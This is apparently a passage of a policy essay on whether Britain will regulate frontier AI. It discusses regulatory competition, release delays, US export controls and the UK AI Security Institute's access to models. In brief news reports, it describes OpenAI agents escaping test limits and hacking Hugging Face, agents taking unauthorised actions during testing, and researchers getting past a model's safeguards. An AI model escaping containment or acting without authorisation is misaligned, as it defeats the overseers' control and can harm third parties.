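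Officials had known about the job since 31 July and thought they could manage the conflict. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that they had agreed safeguards in August, one of which was to keep Clifford out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic. On 6 September Clifford decided to resign. He was to remain until 6 November, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic in the meantime.

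Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, called Clifford a "sovereign gamekeeper" turned "international poacher". Darling's main complaint was that British start-ups would compete for public contracts against a lobbyist who had every important politician's phone number. He also cited an investigation that found an eighth of ARIA's research funding over two years had gone to American technology companies and venture capital groups.

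The episode reflects badly on the officials who thought Clifford could do both jobs. But it does not show that Anthropic had anything to do with the missing bill, which ministers had postponed eighteen months earlier. Clifford had called for quick clarity on frontier regulation in his own plan. The case is also not evidence that officials are lenient with developers because they hope to work for one, though some may be.

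Industry influence could also lead to a law rather than prevent one. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged ministers in *Large language models and generative AI* to "guard against regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests. The committee saw developers of open and closed models each seeking rules that suited them. A rich company with closed models might welcome expensive testing duties if its open-weight rivals could not afford them.

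The state's interests do not seem to have corrupted AISI's testing, since AISI has not hidden its difficulties or played down the risks. Maynard told the July hearing that AISI had been unable to verify the safeguards in the final version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because the testing period was so short. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models, but the limits of its testing were public. AISI's letter to Burnham in November was also blunt. The conflict of interest is more worrying in ministers' case, because they decide whether to act on what the testers find.

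### Does the will to regulate fade?

In a Commons debate on 10 December 2025, Onwurah said that when she worked for Ofcom, Britain had held back from regulating the internet "in order to support innovation". She said large companies then took most of it over, and she thought the result was less creative and less safe than it might have been (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Baroness Harding made a similar argument about social media in June 2026, saying that years of harm and inaction had ended in calls for a ban.

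If AI follows this pattern, ministers will find developers harder to regulate the longer they wait. But British ministers had postponed the bill by February 2025, before their agreements with OpenAI and Google DeepMind and more than a year before the Sovereign AI fund opened. Most of the government's stake in the industry therefore came too late to explain the initial postponement. Perhaps the hope of investment was enough, since a government can be just as careful with a company it wants to attract as with one that has already arrived.

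Some of the will to regulate also returned when Britain's stake in the industry was larger than ever. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. In a September letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that. Ministers added the AI clause to the Cyber Bill in October, and on 30 November Burnham told MPs to see that day as "the start of a new conversation about AI", according to Byrne's transcript. Frightening incidents can evidently push ministers towards regulation even while they are courting the industry.

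It is unclear how long this will last. Methven reported that within a week Reynolds was arguing against a British law and calling concerns about AI "hyperbolic". The hardest test would come if Ineffable Intelligence, which the Sovereign AI fund backs, built a frontier model, because ministers would then have to decide whether to put costly duties on a company they had chosen as a national champion.

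## Why might competition for investment discourage regulation?

Economists and political scientists were debating whether competition for investment weakens regulation long before AI companies existed. Regulatory competition is when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep businesses that could go elsewhere. They might relax existing rules, which critics call a race to the bottom. They might also hesitate to make new ones. *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) discusses this reluctance as "regulatory chill".

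Britain had no frontier AI law to relax, so the accusation against it is that competition for investment discouraged it from introducing one. This is hard to prove, because ministers can fail to introduce a law for many reasons.

### When does competition produce good rules?

The best-known early theory, in Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), was optimistic. Tiebout imagined people choosing a town much as they choose goods in a shop, some for its schools and others for its golf course. If lifeguards' wages rise, so do taxes in beach towns, and residents who never swim have a reason to move inland. People's decisions to move or stay show which services they are willing to pay for, so each town ends up providing roughly what its residents want.

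Tiebout admitted that this was an extreme case. He assumed that people could move freely, knew what every town offered, had many towns to choose from and did not need to live near a job. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures*, Bewley (1981) worked out a rigorous version and found that its assumptions made public services essentially private goods. With more general assumptions, the towns might never settle into a stable pattern, or might settle into a wasteful one.

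Frontier AI fits Tiebout's assumptions badly. Few countries have the electricity and chips to train a frontier model, so developers have few places to choose from. Tiebout also assumed that one town's services do not affect its neighbours. If a model trained in Virginia helps someone attack a British hospital, the patients suffer the consequences of rules they had no part in choosing.

In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, Oates and Schwab studied towns that compete for industry. Local officials want investment because it raises wages, and they can attract it with low taxes or loose pollution limits. If the workers in each town are alike and the majority decides, officials choose not to tax capital, and they tighten the pollution limit until cleaner air is no longer worth the lost wages. Competition does not cause a race to the bottom in this case because the people who would earn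 the higher wages would also be exposed to the pollution.

This result can fail if a town taxes capital. A new factory then brings in revenue as well as wages, which gives officials a reason to allow more smoke. It can also fail if residents' interests differ, since the people who get the jobs may live upwind of the smoke.

Both problems apply to Britain. The government taxes company profits, and tax revenue is one reason it wants Britain to be an AI maker. The engineers a frontier laboratory in London would employ are also a tiny fraction of the people a dangerous model could harm, many of whom live in other countries.

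### Why do governments depend on investors?

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a "privileged position" in politics. Voters blame the government when jobs disappear, but companies decide whether to create them. Ministers cannot order companies to invest, so they have to give them reasons to. Hans Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to the German state of Brandenburg, where a social democratic government dealt with Elon Musk over a Tesla factory. On Lindblom's account, business can have this influence without making threats, as when a minister who wants a data centre can guess what its builder would dislike.

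According to Thomas McNaugher's account of Lindblom's book, Lindblom noticed that defence companies accept a lot of government control in return for assured profits, and proposed a remedy based on the idea that other industries might do the same. Clifford's plan to trade sites, data and investment for influence over developers was similar. But a defence company may depend on its government for most of its sales, whereas the British state is a minor customer of OpenAI.

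Hirschman (1978), in *Exit, Voice, and the State*, explained why this dependence is worse for some countries than for others. People who dislike a policy can complain, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu and Adam Smith welcomed merchants' ability to move their money abroad because it restrained grasping rulers. Hirschman thought exit had since become a "serious menace" because the rich could use it to fight taxes and social reforms. Even when they failed to stop a reform, they made it more expensive.

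Hirschman added that the threat of exit is much weaker in the largest countries, where investors feel they have nowhere else to go and try to influence public opinion and policy instead. This fits frontier AI fairly well. An American developer could hardly leave the United States, so it lobbies in Washington. In London it can lobby and also hint that it might build its next data centre in Norway. If Hirschman was right, competition for investment should discourage regulation less in the United States than in a middle power, meaning a state with real economic and technical weight that cannot set the terms of frontier AI alone.

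Others thought the dependence was exaggerated. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) built a formal model of a government that moves income from owners to workers. They found that with the right taxes and transfers, the government could divide income between the two groups in almost any way without reducing investment. For example, a tax that spares reinvested profits gives owners no reason to stop investing. But the same policy can reduce investment before it takes effect if owners expect it, perhaps because they take their money out first.

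Britain has been waiting for the promised law since July 2024, so Przeworski and Wallerstein's model strengthens the case for either passing it or dropping it. The wait probably has little effect on investment, though, because a duty to test an AI model would cost a company's owners far less than a tax on profits.

### A game with two countries

A simple game shows when competition for investment would stop a country from regulating. The numbers are only illustrative. Two countries each decide whether to regulate frontier developers. Each country's rules make both countries safer, which is worth 2 to each of them. If only one country regulates, the other takes investment worth *s* from it. One country's payoffs are as follows, and the other's are the mirror image:

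| | The other country regulates | The other country does not |
|---|---|---|
| This country regulates | 4 | 2 − *s* |
| This country does not | 2 + *s* | 0 |

Suppose first that the investment is worth 3. Each country gets 4 if both regulate and 0 if neither does. If only one regulates, it gets −1 and its rival gets 5. Each country is better off without rules whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 4 and 0 is more than −1. So neither regulates, and each gets 0 instead of the 4 it would get if both did.

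If the investment is worth only 1, a country that regulates alone gets 1 and its rival gets 3. Each country then does better by regulating, because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other regulates and 1 rather than 0 if the other doesn't. Both countries regulate without needing an agreement.

A government regulates if its rules benefit its own country by more than the investment it would lose. That benefit is 2, so the switch comes at *s* = 2. The government ignores the benefit of 2 that its rules give the other country, which is why both countries can end up worse off.

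The size of *s* depends partly on how mobile the investment is. If a country has investment worth 6 and half of it would leave, *s* is 3. If only a sixth would leave, *s* is 1. A large market also tends to lower *s*, because companies want staff and data centres near their most important customers.

The threshold depends on how much of the safety benefit a country keeps. Suppose a middle power's rules still produce benefits worth 4 in total, but only 1 of that goes to its own people. Its threshold falls from 2 to 1, so it would give up the rules to save a smaller investment. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population and would probably keep only a small share of the benefit from making a widely used model safer.

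Burnham wants to agree international principles before considering a British law. If *s* is above the threshold, he is right that countries need to move together, though each would still be tempted to break the agreement for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. If *s* is below the threshold, Britain would gain by legislating now.

Ministers can only estimate how much investment Britain would lose by regulating, and developers have a strong incentive to make that loss look large, as OpenAI perhaps did when it paused Stargate UK. A government that believes too many such warnings may hold back from regulating even if no developer would have left.

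### Would developers leave to escape a location rule?

A developer can credibly threaten to move its work abroad if another country has laxer rules and enough electricity, and if moving would cost less than obeying a rule based on where the work is done.

Training is probably the easiest part of an AI developer's business to move, because the developer has to find computing capacity for each new model and can look for it somewhere else. A finished data centre is much harder to move, so its owner has the most bargaining power before building starts. After the owner has spent £2 billion on a site, the government's bargaining position is stronger. Companies know this, so they may ask for promises about regulation before they build.

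Researchers fall somewhere in between. Google could not easily move all of DeepMind's staff out of London, because many would presumably resign, but it could hire the next few hundred in California. Hirschman thought small states could discourage people from leaving by offering public goods, and London's universities and large community of AI researchers may have the same effect.

Writing in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) thought the Act's costs were more likely to affect where manufacturers built new plants than to make them move existing ones. They also expected research to leave the EU if the Act regulated research and development directly, whether or not a company had put a product on the market. A similar risk would be serious for Britain because its best claim to be an AI maker is a research laboratory.

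The game overstates the safety benefit of location rules by assuming that a country's rules make people safer even after some of the industry has left. If a developer moves the same dangerous work to Virginia, Britain loses both the investment and the safety benefit.

Suppose this happens completely, so that rules in one country alone protect nobody. With *s* = 3, a country that regulates alone gets −3 and its rival gets 3, so neither would want to go first. But once both have rules, neither wants to drop them, because each gets 4 by keeping them and would get 3 by dropping them. An international agreement on how companies train models might therefore be hard to start but fairly easy to keep, provided countries can check on each other.

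For now, a rule that applied only to frontier AI models trained in Britain would probably drive away little investment, because expensive electricity and copyright law already keep most frontier training out of the country. It would also give people very little protection. Both the lost investment and the protection would grow if Britain succeeded in becoming an "AI maker".

### Would developers stop selling to escape a market rule?

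A developer cannot escape a market rule by moving its laboratory. It must either comply or stop selling in the country. Theories in which strict rules spread start from this point.

David Vogel, an American political scientist, used the term "California effect" for the way strict rules in one market can raise standards elsewhere. California has many car buyers and strict limits on exhaust fumes, so a manufacturer that wants to sell there has to build cleaner cars, and may find it cheaper to build them for everyone. It then has a reason to want other places to adopt the same standard, because its less advanced competitors would struggle to meet it.

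Perkins and Neumayer describe how acid rain led the German government in the 1980s to press for car emission limits across Europe similar to the stricter ones in the United States. This was much easier to support because German carmakers exported a lot to the United States and already knew how to meet its limits. Some of their European rivals would have had to do more to meet them.

In *Exporting Standards*, Bradford (2014) named the same process the "Brussels effect" when it starts in the European Union. She argued that a government can set standards for the world if it has a large market, can enforce its rules and is willing to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a different version for each place.

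In Siegmann and Anderljung's account, a company facing a strict new rule in one market first decides whether to stay there and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, partly because the EU had about 15% of the world's economic output. The same method would give Britain 2% or 3%, so Britain is unlikely to set standards for the world in the way that Brussels can.

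To protect its own people, Britain mainly needs developers to stay. Suppose a developer makes £300 million a year in Britain, and a British law would require it to spend £10 million on testing its models. Leaving would cost it thirty times as much as complying. If the law instead required changes costing £400 million a year, a threat to leave would be believable.

Competition between AI developers weakens a developer's threat to leave Britain over regulation. If OpenAI left, its British customers could switch to Anthropic or Google, unless all three left together. A similar law in a larger market would also weaken the threat, because a developer that has already tested a model to meet EU or Californian rules can reuse much of that work in Britain.

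The threat is stronger if the developer worries that other countries will copy Britain. It might then give up £300 million in Britain to discourage much more expensive rules elsewhere. It could also delay a product in Britain rather than withdraw it, which costs less and still annoys voters. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that some companies would launch in other markets first. Records of when and where companies release their models are a better guide to how often this happens than companies' warnings.

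A developer could also cancel a data centre to punish Britain for imposing a rule on companies that sell there. It would still have to follow the rule while it sold in Britain, and it would lose whatever had made the site attractive. It might do this once to frighten other governments, but doing it repeatedly would be expensive.

Frontier testing also helps a small market because what a developer learns from it applies to every copy of a model. A developer can easily switch a chatbot's filters on in one country and off in another. But if it tests a model for AISI and finds that the model can break into banks, it would look reckless if it fixed only the British copy. A British testing rule could therefore protect people in many countries, even though Britain would bear most of the political risk of introducing it.

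Evidence of an AI Brussels effect is still thin. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of data from 2,973 companies. Of those that cited the Act in their disclosures, 47% had headquarters outside the EU. This shows that foreign companies are paying attention to the law, but a company can mention a law in its annual report without changing its products.

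Privacy law provides firmer evidence. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study of popular websites, which found that 58% gave American users two of the main rights in the EU's data protection law, the right to have their data deleted and the right to take it elsewhere. The websites could have offered these rights only to Europeans, but many evidently did not think two systems were worth running, or did not want to explain to Americans why they had fewer rights.

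### What happened in other industries?

Under the theory of regulatory chill, companies are willing to move to avoid regulation, and governments hold back from regulating because they fear losing them. Most research on pollution havens, places whose weak rules attract polluting industries, focuses on the companies' behaviour.

*Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), by the economists Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor, compared 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. The industries whose pollution-control costs rose most also had the largest increases in net imports from Canada and Mexico. In the average industry, the effect of regulation equalled about 10% of the growth in trade.

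Rema Hanna's *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010) followed American multinationals between 1966 and 1999. Hanna found that amendments to the Clean Air Act caused regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. These companies did not favour poor countries over rich ones.

Companies do respond to strict rules, but most of the industry stays. Bradford similarly concluded that companies have not moved to pollution havens "in large numbers", though some have. It is hard to say whether frontier developers would move more readily. Their next training run is easier to relocate than a steelworks, but they may have less reason to move it. A steelworks might need very expensive equipment to meet a pollution limit, while testing a model costs little compared with training it.

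Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984 and found that governments tended to reduce the tax burden on companies when business investment was low, especially in an economic crisis. The response was fairly small and depended on politics, and Swank concluded that "governments have choices". Some may have cut taxes because it suited their supporters as well as investors.

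Perkins and Neumayer tested for the opposite effect, using car-emission standards in up to 147 developing countries. They graded each country from 0 to 4 according to which European standard its rules matched, then tested whether countries that exported more cars and parts to markets with strict standards had stricter rules.

An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of exports to strict markets raised the odds of a country having a standard one grade stricter by 90.2%. If the chance had been 50%, it would rise to about 66%. The result also held when the same countries were followed from 1993 to 2008, so a fixed feature of the countries is less likely to explain it.

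Countries with more foreign investment in their car industry had stricter standards, the opposite of what we would expect if governments relaxed their rules to attract car companies. An increase of one standard deviation in this investment was associated with 44.7% higher odds of a stricter standard. But the relationship disappeared when Perkins and Neumayer added measures of general openness to trade and investment. It was also not significant in the study over time, which they attributed to gaps in the investment data. I think these results are a reason to doubt that foreign investment weakens standards, but not good evidence that it strengthens them.

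The California effect does not seem to extend to every kind of regulation. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, examined how much American states' pollution rules cost companies overall between 1977 and 1994, and found that California had "at best a minor role" in what other states did. This makes sense if strict car standards spread because carmakers want to sell in California, since a factory in Ohio can sell its goods in California without meeting Californian rules on chimneys.

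The introduction to *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, a collection of essays inspired by Vogel's work, says that virtually all scholars who have studied the race to the bottom dispute it. The essays found that many national differences persisted, along with some movement towards stricter rules. These findings are encouraging for supporters of a British market rule but less reassuring about location rules. They provide little evidence about regulatory chill, because a country can keep its old rules while failing to make new ones for a new technology.

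### Banks and embryos

Britain has experience of regulating industries that can move abroad. Before the financial crisis of 2008, ministers wanted London to compete with New York for international banking. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 required the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised the banks, to consider Britain's competitive position. In 2005 the chancellor, Gordon Brown, told business leaders that he wanted regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

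Northern Rock suffered a bank run in September 2007, and the government nationalised it the following February. The government later put more than £45 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS). In its 2011 report on RBS's failure, the FSA acknowledged that it had supervised the bank too lightly, and described the political pressure it had faced to keep regulation light-touch and protect London's competitiveness.

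Bank supervision before the financial crisis is probably the best British example of competition for investment weakening regulation. Ministers could easily see the jobs and tax that banks brought to London, while the risk of a crash was uncertain and fell on everyone. Competition for investment does not explain all of the failure, because banks also collapsed in countries with other systems of supervision. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender based in Newcastle, was also unlikely to move to New York. But a supervisor used to being gentle with companies that could leave may treat other companies the same way.

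After the financial crisis made politicians much tougher on banks, Parliament replaced the FSA in 2013 and did not give its successors the old instruction about competitiveness. Ten years later, politicians again wanted to attract banks, and Parliament gave the regulators a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness.

Embryo research is the more hopeful precedent. In 1984, Mary Warnock's committee recommended that scientists should need a licence to study human embryos and should not keep them alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament adopted both ideas in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority began work the next year. Doing this research without a licence is a crime.

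Britain became one of the leading places for the work even though this strict rule applies by location, so a scientist could escape it by moving to a country with no such law. In 2016 the authority allowed researchers at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit the genes of human embryos.

The licence was valuable to the scientists because they had faced a possible ban. In 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill to prohibit research on human embryos, though it later ran out of time. A regulator reassured enough people for the research to go ahead. Frontier AI developers, however, can already work in Britain without a licence, and one would mainly bring them costs. If Sobel's proposal to ban superintelligence gained as much support as the 1985 bill did, they might begin to see a regulator as protection.

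The amount of money at stake also differed. Governments and charities pay for much of the research on embryos, and no minister expected it to transform the economy, so *s* in the game was small. Ministers thought *s* was very large for banking.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development in Britain. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority shows that such a body can work. But if ministers come to see frontier AI as they once saw banking, they may press the new regulator for a light touch, as they did the Financial Services Authority. Parliament would also need to protect the regulator's independence and keep competitiveness out of its duties.

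### What would count as evidence?

Critics of the maker policy could say that competition for investment "structurally discourages" a middle power from regulating frontier developers. This explains very little if it means only that ministers think about investment, as ministers in nearly every government do. A single frontier law in a country that courts developers would disprove the stronger claim that no middle power can ever regulate them.

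If competition for investment discourages regulation, then of two otherwise similar governments, the one with more frontier AI investment to lose should adopt weaker obligations for frontier AI, or adopt them later. If the effect is structural, it should occur whichever party is in power, and even if no company makes a threat. One minister giving in to a persuasive lobbyist would not be enough to show a structural effect.

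Swank tested the effect of investment on taxes using twenty years of data from 16 countries. A similar test for frontier AI obligations would be difficult because only a few governments have seriously considered them, nearly all since 2023, and those governments differ in many other ways.

Researchers could learn more by studying how one government treats different rules. If fear of losing investment is the cause, ministers would resist rules for developers based in the country more than rules for anyone selling there. They would be more willing to regulate when rival countries adopt similar laws, because developers then have fewer places to go, and once a developer has built something expensive that it cannot move.

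Competition for investment would be a weak explanation if ministers kept refusing an inexpensive market rule that developers had already accepted and larger markets had already adopted. Such a rule would put little investment at risk, so their reluctance would need another cause, such as pressure from Washington or lack of interest.

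## Would a British law cost Britain access to frontier models?

Most of the arguments against a frontier law had been about losing investment. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued on the BBC against making independent testing before release a legal duty. He warned that Britain might take that step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to Constantin's *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (2026). He added that this was not something "any one country could pass a law for", as quoted in Faisal's *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (2026).

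Whether one country could pass the law depends on which law he meant. On the same programme Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, called for a pause in AI training. Britain cannot pause training in California. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Reynolds stressed that much frontier development happens in the United States and China. But Britain could make testing a condition of selling AI in its market. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

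Reynolds also said that proposing rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. This is hard to reconcile with his warning about access, which makes sense only if a British law would affect American companies. If the law had no one to regulate, no developer would have a reason to withhold a model because of it.

Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear. That is true, but Britain has food safety laws even though they don't make the risks from food disappear.

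A few days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. She also thought legal regulation would be too slow, so she and Reynolds may hold similar views. However, Britain already had roughly such a norm in September 2026, when AISI lost its access to new American models.

"Access" can mean commercial access, which lets people and businesses in Britain use a model, or AISI's access to models before their release. Britain can have one without the other. In June 2026, for example, British customers lost commercial access to a model whose safeguards AISI had already tested.

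### How often do new models reach Britain late?

The best evidence on commercial access comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

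| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for one web app | None |

The British figure is about 26 releases in eight years. The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by ability. The EU's only delay among the top-ranked models was for Claude 3 Opus, and it affected only people who wanted to use Anthropic's website. European companies could build the model into their products on the same day as American companies.

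Delays also became rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the models the four companies released publicly reached Britain or the EU late. The researchers suggested that the companies had become more commercial, with more reason to sell everywhere, and that regulators had made the rules clearer.

Some of the findings support Reynolds. The researchers found 68 cases of companies delaying or not releasing models, apparently counting the EU and Britain separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. They attributed only nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

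But the law was mostly data protection law, and the main difficulty was training on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that any other law, including the EU's AI Act, had delayed a model.

Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws. To explain the gap between 7% and 11%, the researchers pointed to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Meta's experience fits this explanation. In June 2024 it paused plans to train its models on Facebook and Instagram posts from Britain and the EU after regulators raised concerns. It resumed in Britain that September but did not start in the EU until May 2025. Its AI assistant reached Britain in October 2024, about five months before it reached the EU.

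A testing duty would probably cause fewer delays than data protection law has. If a regulator decides that a company had no right to train on certain data, the company may have to retrain its model, which is slow and very expensive. A testing duty would only require the company to give AISI access to a finished model and perhaps help from some staff. The record on data protection is a better warning about vague laws, such as the general duty to prevent harm that Byrne's committee proposed, which could cause similar delays if developers had to wait years to learn what it required.

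### What the release data leave out

Elle Smith, who criticised the Cyber Bill's AI clause, cites the 7% figure as proof that "regulatory friction" already delays Britain's access to frontier models. But the figure counts minor releases and flagship models equally, and by the researchers' own measure, Britain never had to wait for the best model available.

Smith has a stronger argument about the harm a delay could do. In October 2026 somebody used OpenAI's tools to find a security flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts think 70% of websites use. If attackers abroad get a model like that two weeks before British companies do, they can look for flaws that nobody in Britain has had the chance to fix. A short wait for a model that is very good at hacking could therefore be dangerous, whereas in 2023 a late chatbot was only a nuisance.

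The attribution to regulation is also uncertain, as the researchers acknowledged. Public sources largely reflect what companies choose to disclose, and a company whose product isn't ready may prefer to blame EU rules, so 56 could be too high.

The biggest limitation of Figueiredo's *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (2026) is that no government in the study was enforcing frontier obligations on these companies. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce them until August 2026, two months after the data end. The paper warns that enforcement could create new barriers.

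It is too early to know whether it has. Over the eight years, the four companies averaged about four releases a month, so at that pace they would have made about 16 between early August and early December 2026. Even if the EU's old delay rate of 11% still applied, there would be about a one in six chance that none of those releases was delayed. Finding no delays since August would therefore be weak evidence that the AI Act is harmless.

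Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only, the clearest case since August of a model that Europeans could not get. The AI Act is unlikely to be the reason, because Britain has no such law and was left out too.

John Lidiard, one of the researchers, concluded in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules. Reynolds used the risk of delays to argue against a frontier law, but Lidiard's conclusion supports writing one carefully.

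### How American export controls took Fable 5 from Britain

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Three days later the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, as Jeremy Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

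According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

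In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Tristan Bove reports that Washington first let Mythos 5 return for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over when its international partners could use Mythos 5 again.

British customers therefore went without Anthropic's most powerful public model for nearly three weeks, but British law was not the cause. AISI's testing of the model's safeguards did not prevent the loss of access either. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that AISI and the US government had both spent weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards.

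The order applied to every foreign country, so it was not a punishment for anything Britain had done. But Britain was not exempted even though it had no frontier AI law. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, was astonished that the administration would support selling advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain.

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI thought American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access to frontier models than regulation. They also noted that developers were offering some of their most capable specialised models, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber, only to selected organisations. If more frontier models are released this way, a country's access could depend more on whether its organisations are selected than on its regulations.

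Reynolds could reply that this strengthens his case. If Washington can take a model away from Britain in an evening, ministers have good reason not to annoy it with a law aimed at American companies. He may be right, but in June the American government was worried about foreigners getting past a model's safeguards, and a British duty to test those safeguards would presumably make that less likely.

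### Why do developers let AISI test their models?

Developers give AISI pre-release access partly because they get free help from people with unusual skills. Anthropic explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that governments have knowledge of cyberattacks, intelligence and national security threats that a company may lack. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.

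Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its models, and some models without protection, so that the testers could see what an attacker might gain. They found several weaknesses, one serious enough that Anthropic redesigned how its safeguards worked instead of just fixing the fault. The company said the best results came from long collaboration, sometimes with daily contact.

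This kind of cooperation would be hard to require by law. Parliament could force a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it could not make the company volunteer its concerns about the model or answer an engineer's questions late at night. Ministers have reason to be careful about a law that might replace willing cooperation with the legal minimum.

Developers can also use AISI's work to defend themselves, as Anthropic did in June when it cited the institute's tests as evidence that Fable 5 was safe enough to sell. An outside expert's opinion is more credible than a company's own, particularly when the expert is known to criticise companies.

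AISI does criticise the companies that give it access, which is one drawback for them of doing so. In August 2026 its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, investigators found no real-world harm, but Anthropic admitted failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. It also paused some of its outside cyber evaluations.

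### How AISI lost and regained its access

A few weeks later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The pause in outside evaluations may have contributed, but it cannot fully explain the decision, because Anthropic reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. AISI had tested Mythos 5 even while that model was restricted to Americans.

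British officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist to please the Trump administration, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office would not criticise Anthropic. It pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release just a week earlier, which suggested that Anthropic's decision to skip the tests was not part of a wider pattern.

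News reports soon undermined that explanation. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two more GPT-6 models, as Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported. Two days later Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the American government had tested them.

A senior American official told Politico that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing new models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, quoted in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026): "Because they're American companies". Going first makes sense when a model is good at finding security flaws, since the first government to use it can fix its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. It also leaves British systems exposed for longer.

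The Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request by 11 October. Mike Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had worked "to retain access", which makes it sound as if Britain had never lost it. The American position on safety was also shifting. On 9 October Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

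If Reynolds is right, access should get worse when Britain threatens to regulate and better when it holds back. In 2026 something closer to the opposite happened. AISI lost access when Britain had no frontier law and ministers were resisting one. It regained access the same weekend newspapers reported Narayan's plans for tougher rules. Ministers tabled the AI clause in the Cyber Bill a week later, and in early December AISI was still reporting test results for OpenAI's newest tools.

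This is only one episode, and the clause was not yet in force. Washington might react differently to a law that gave AISI a right of access to every new model. But access in 2026 seems to have depended mostly on what the White House wanted and how well British ministers could talk to it.

### Would a legal right to test models help?

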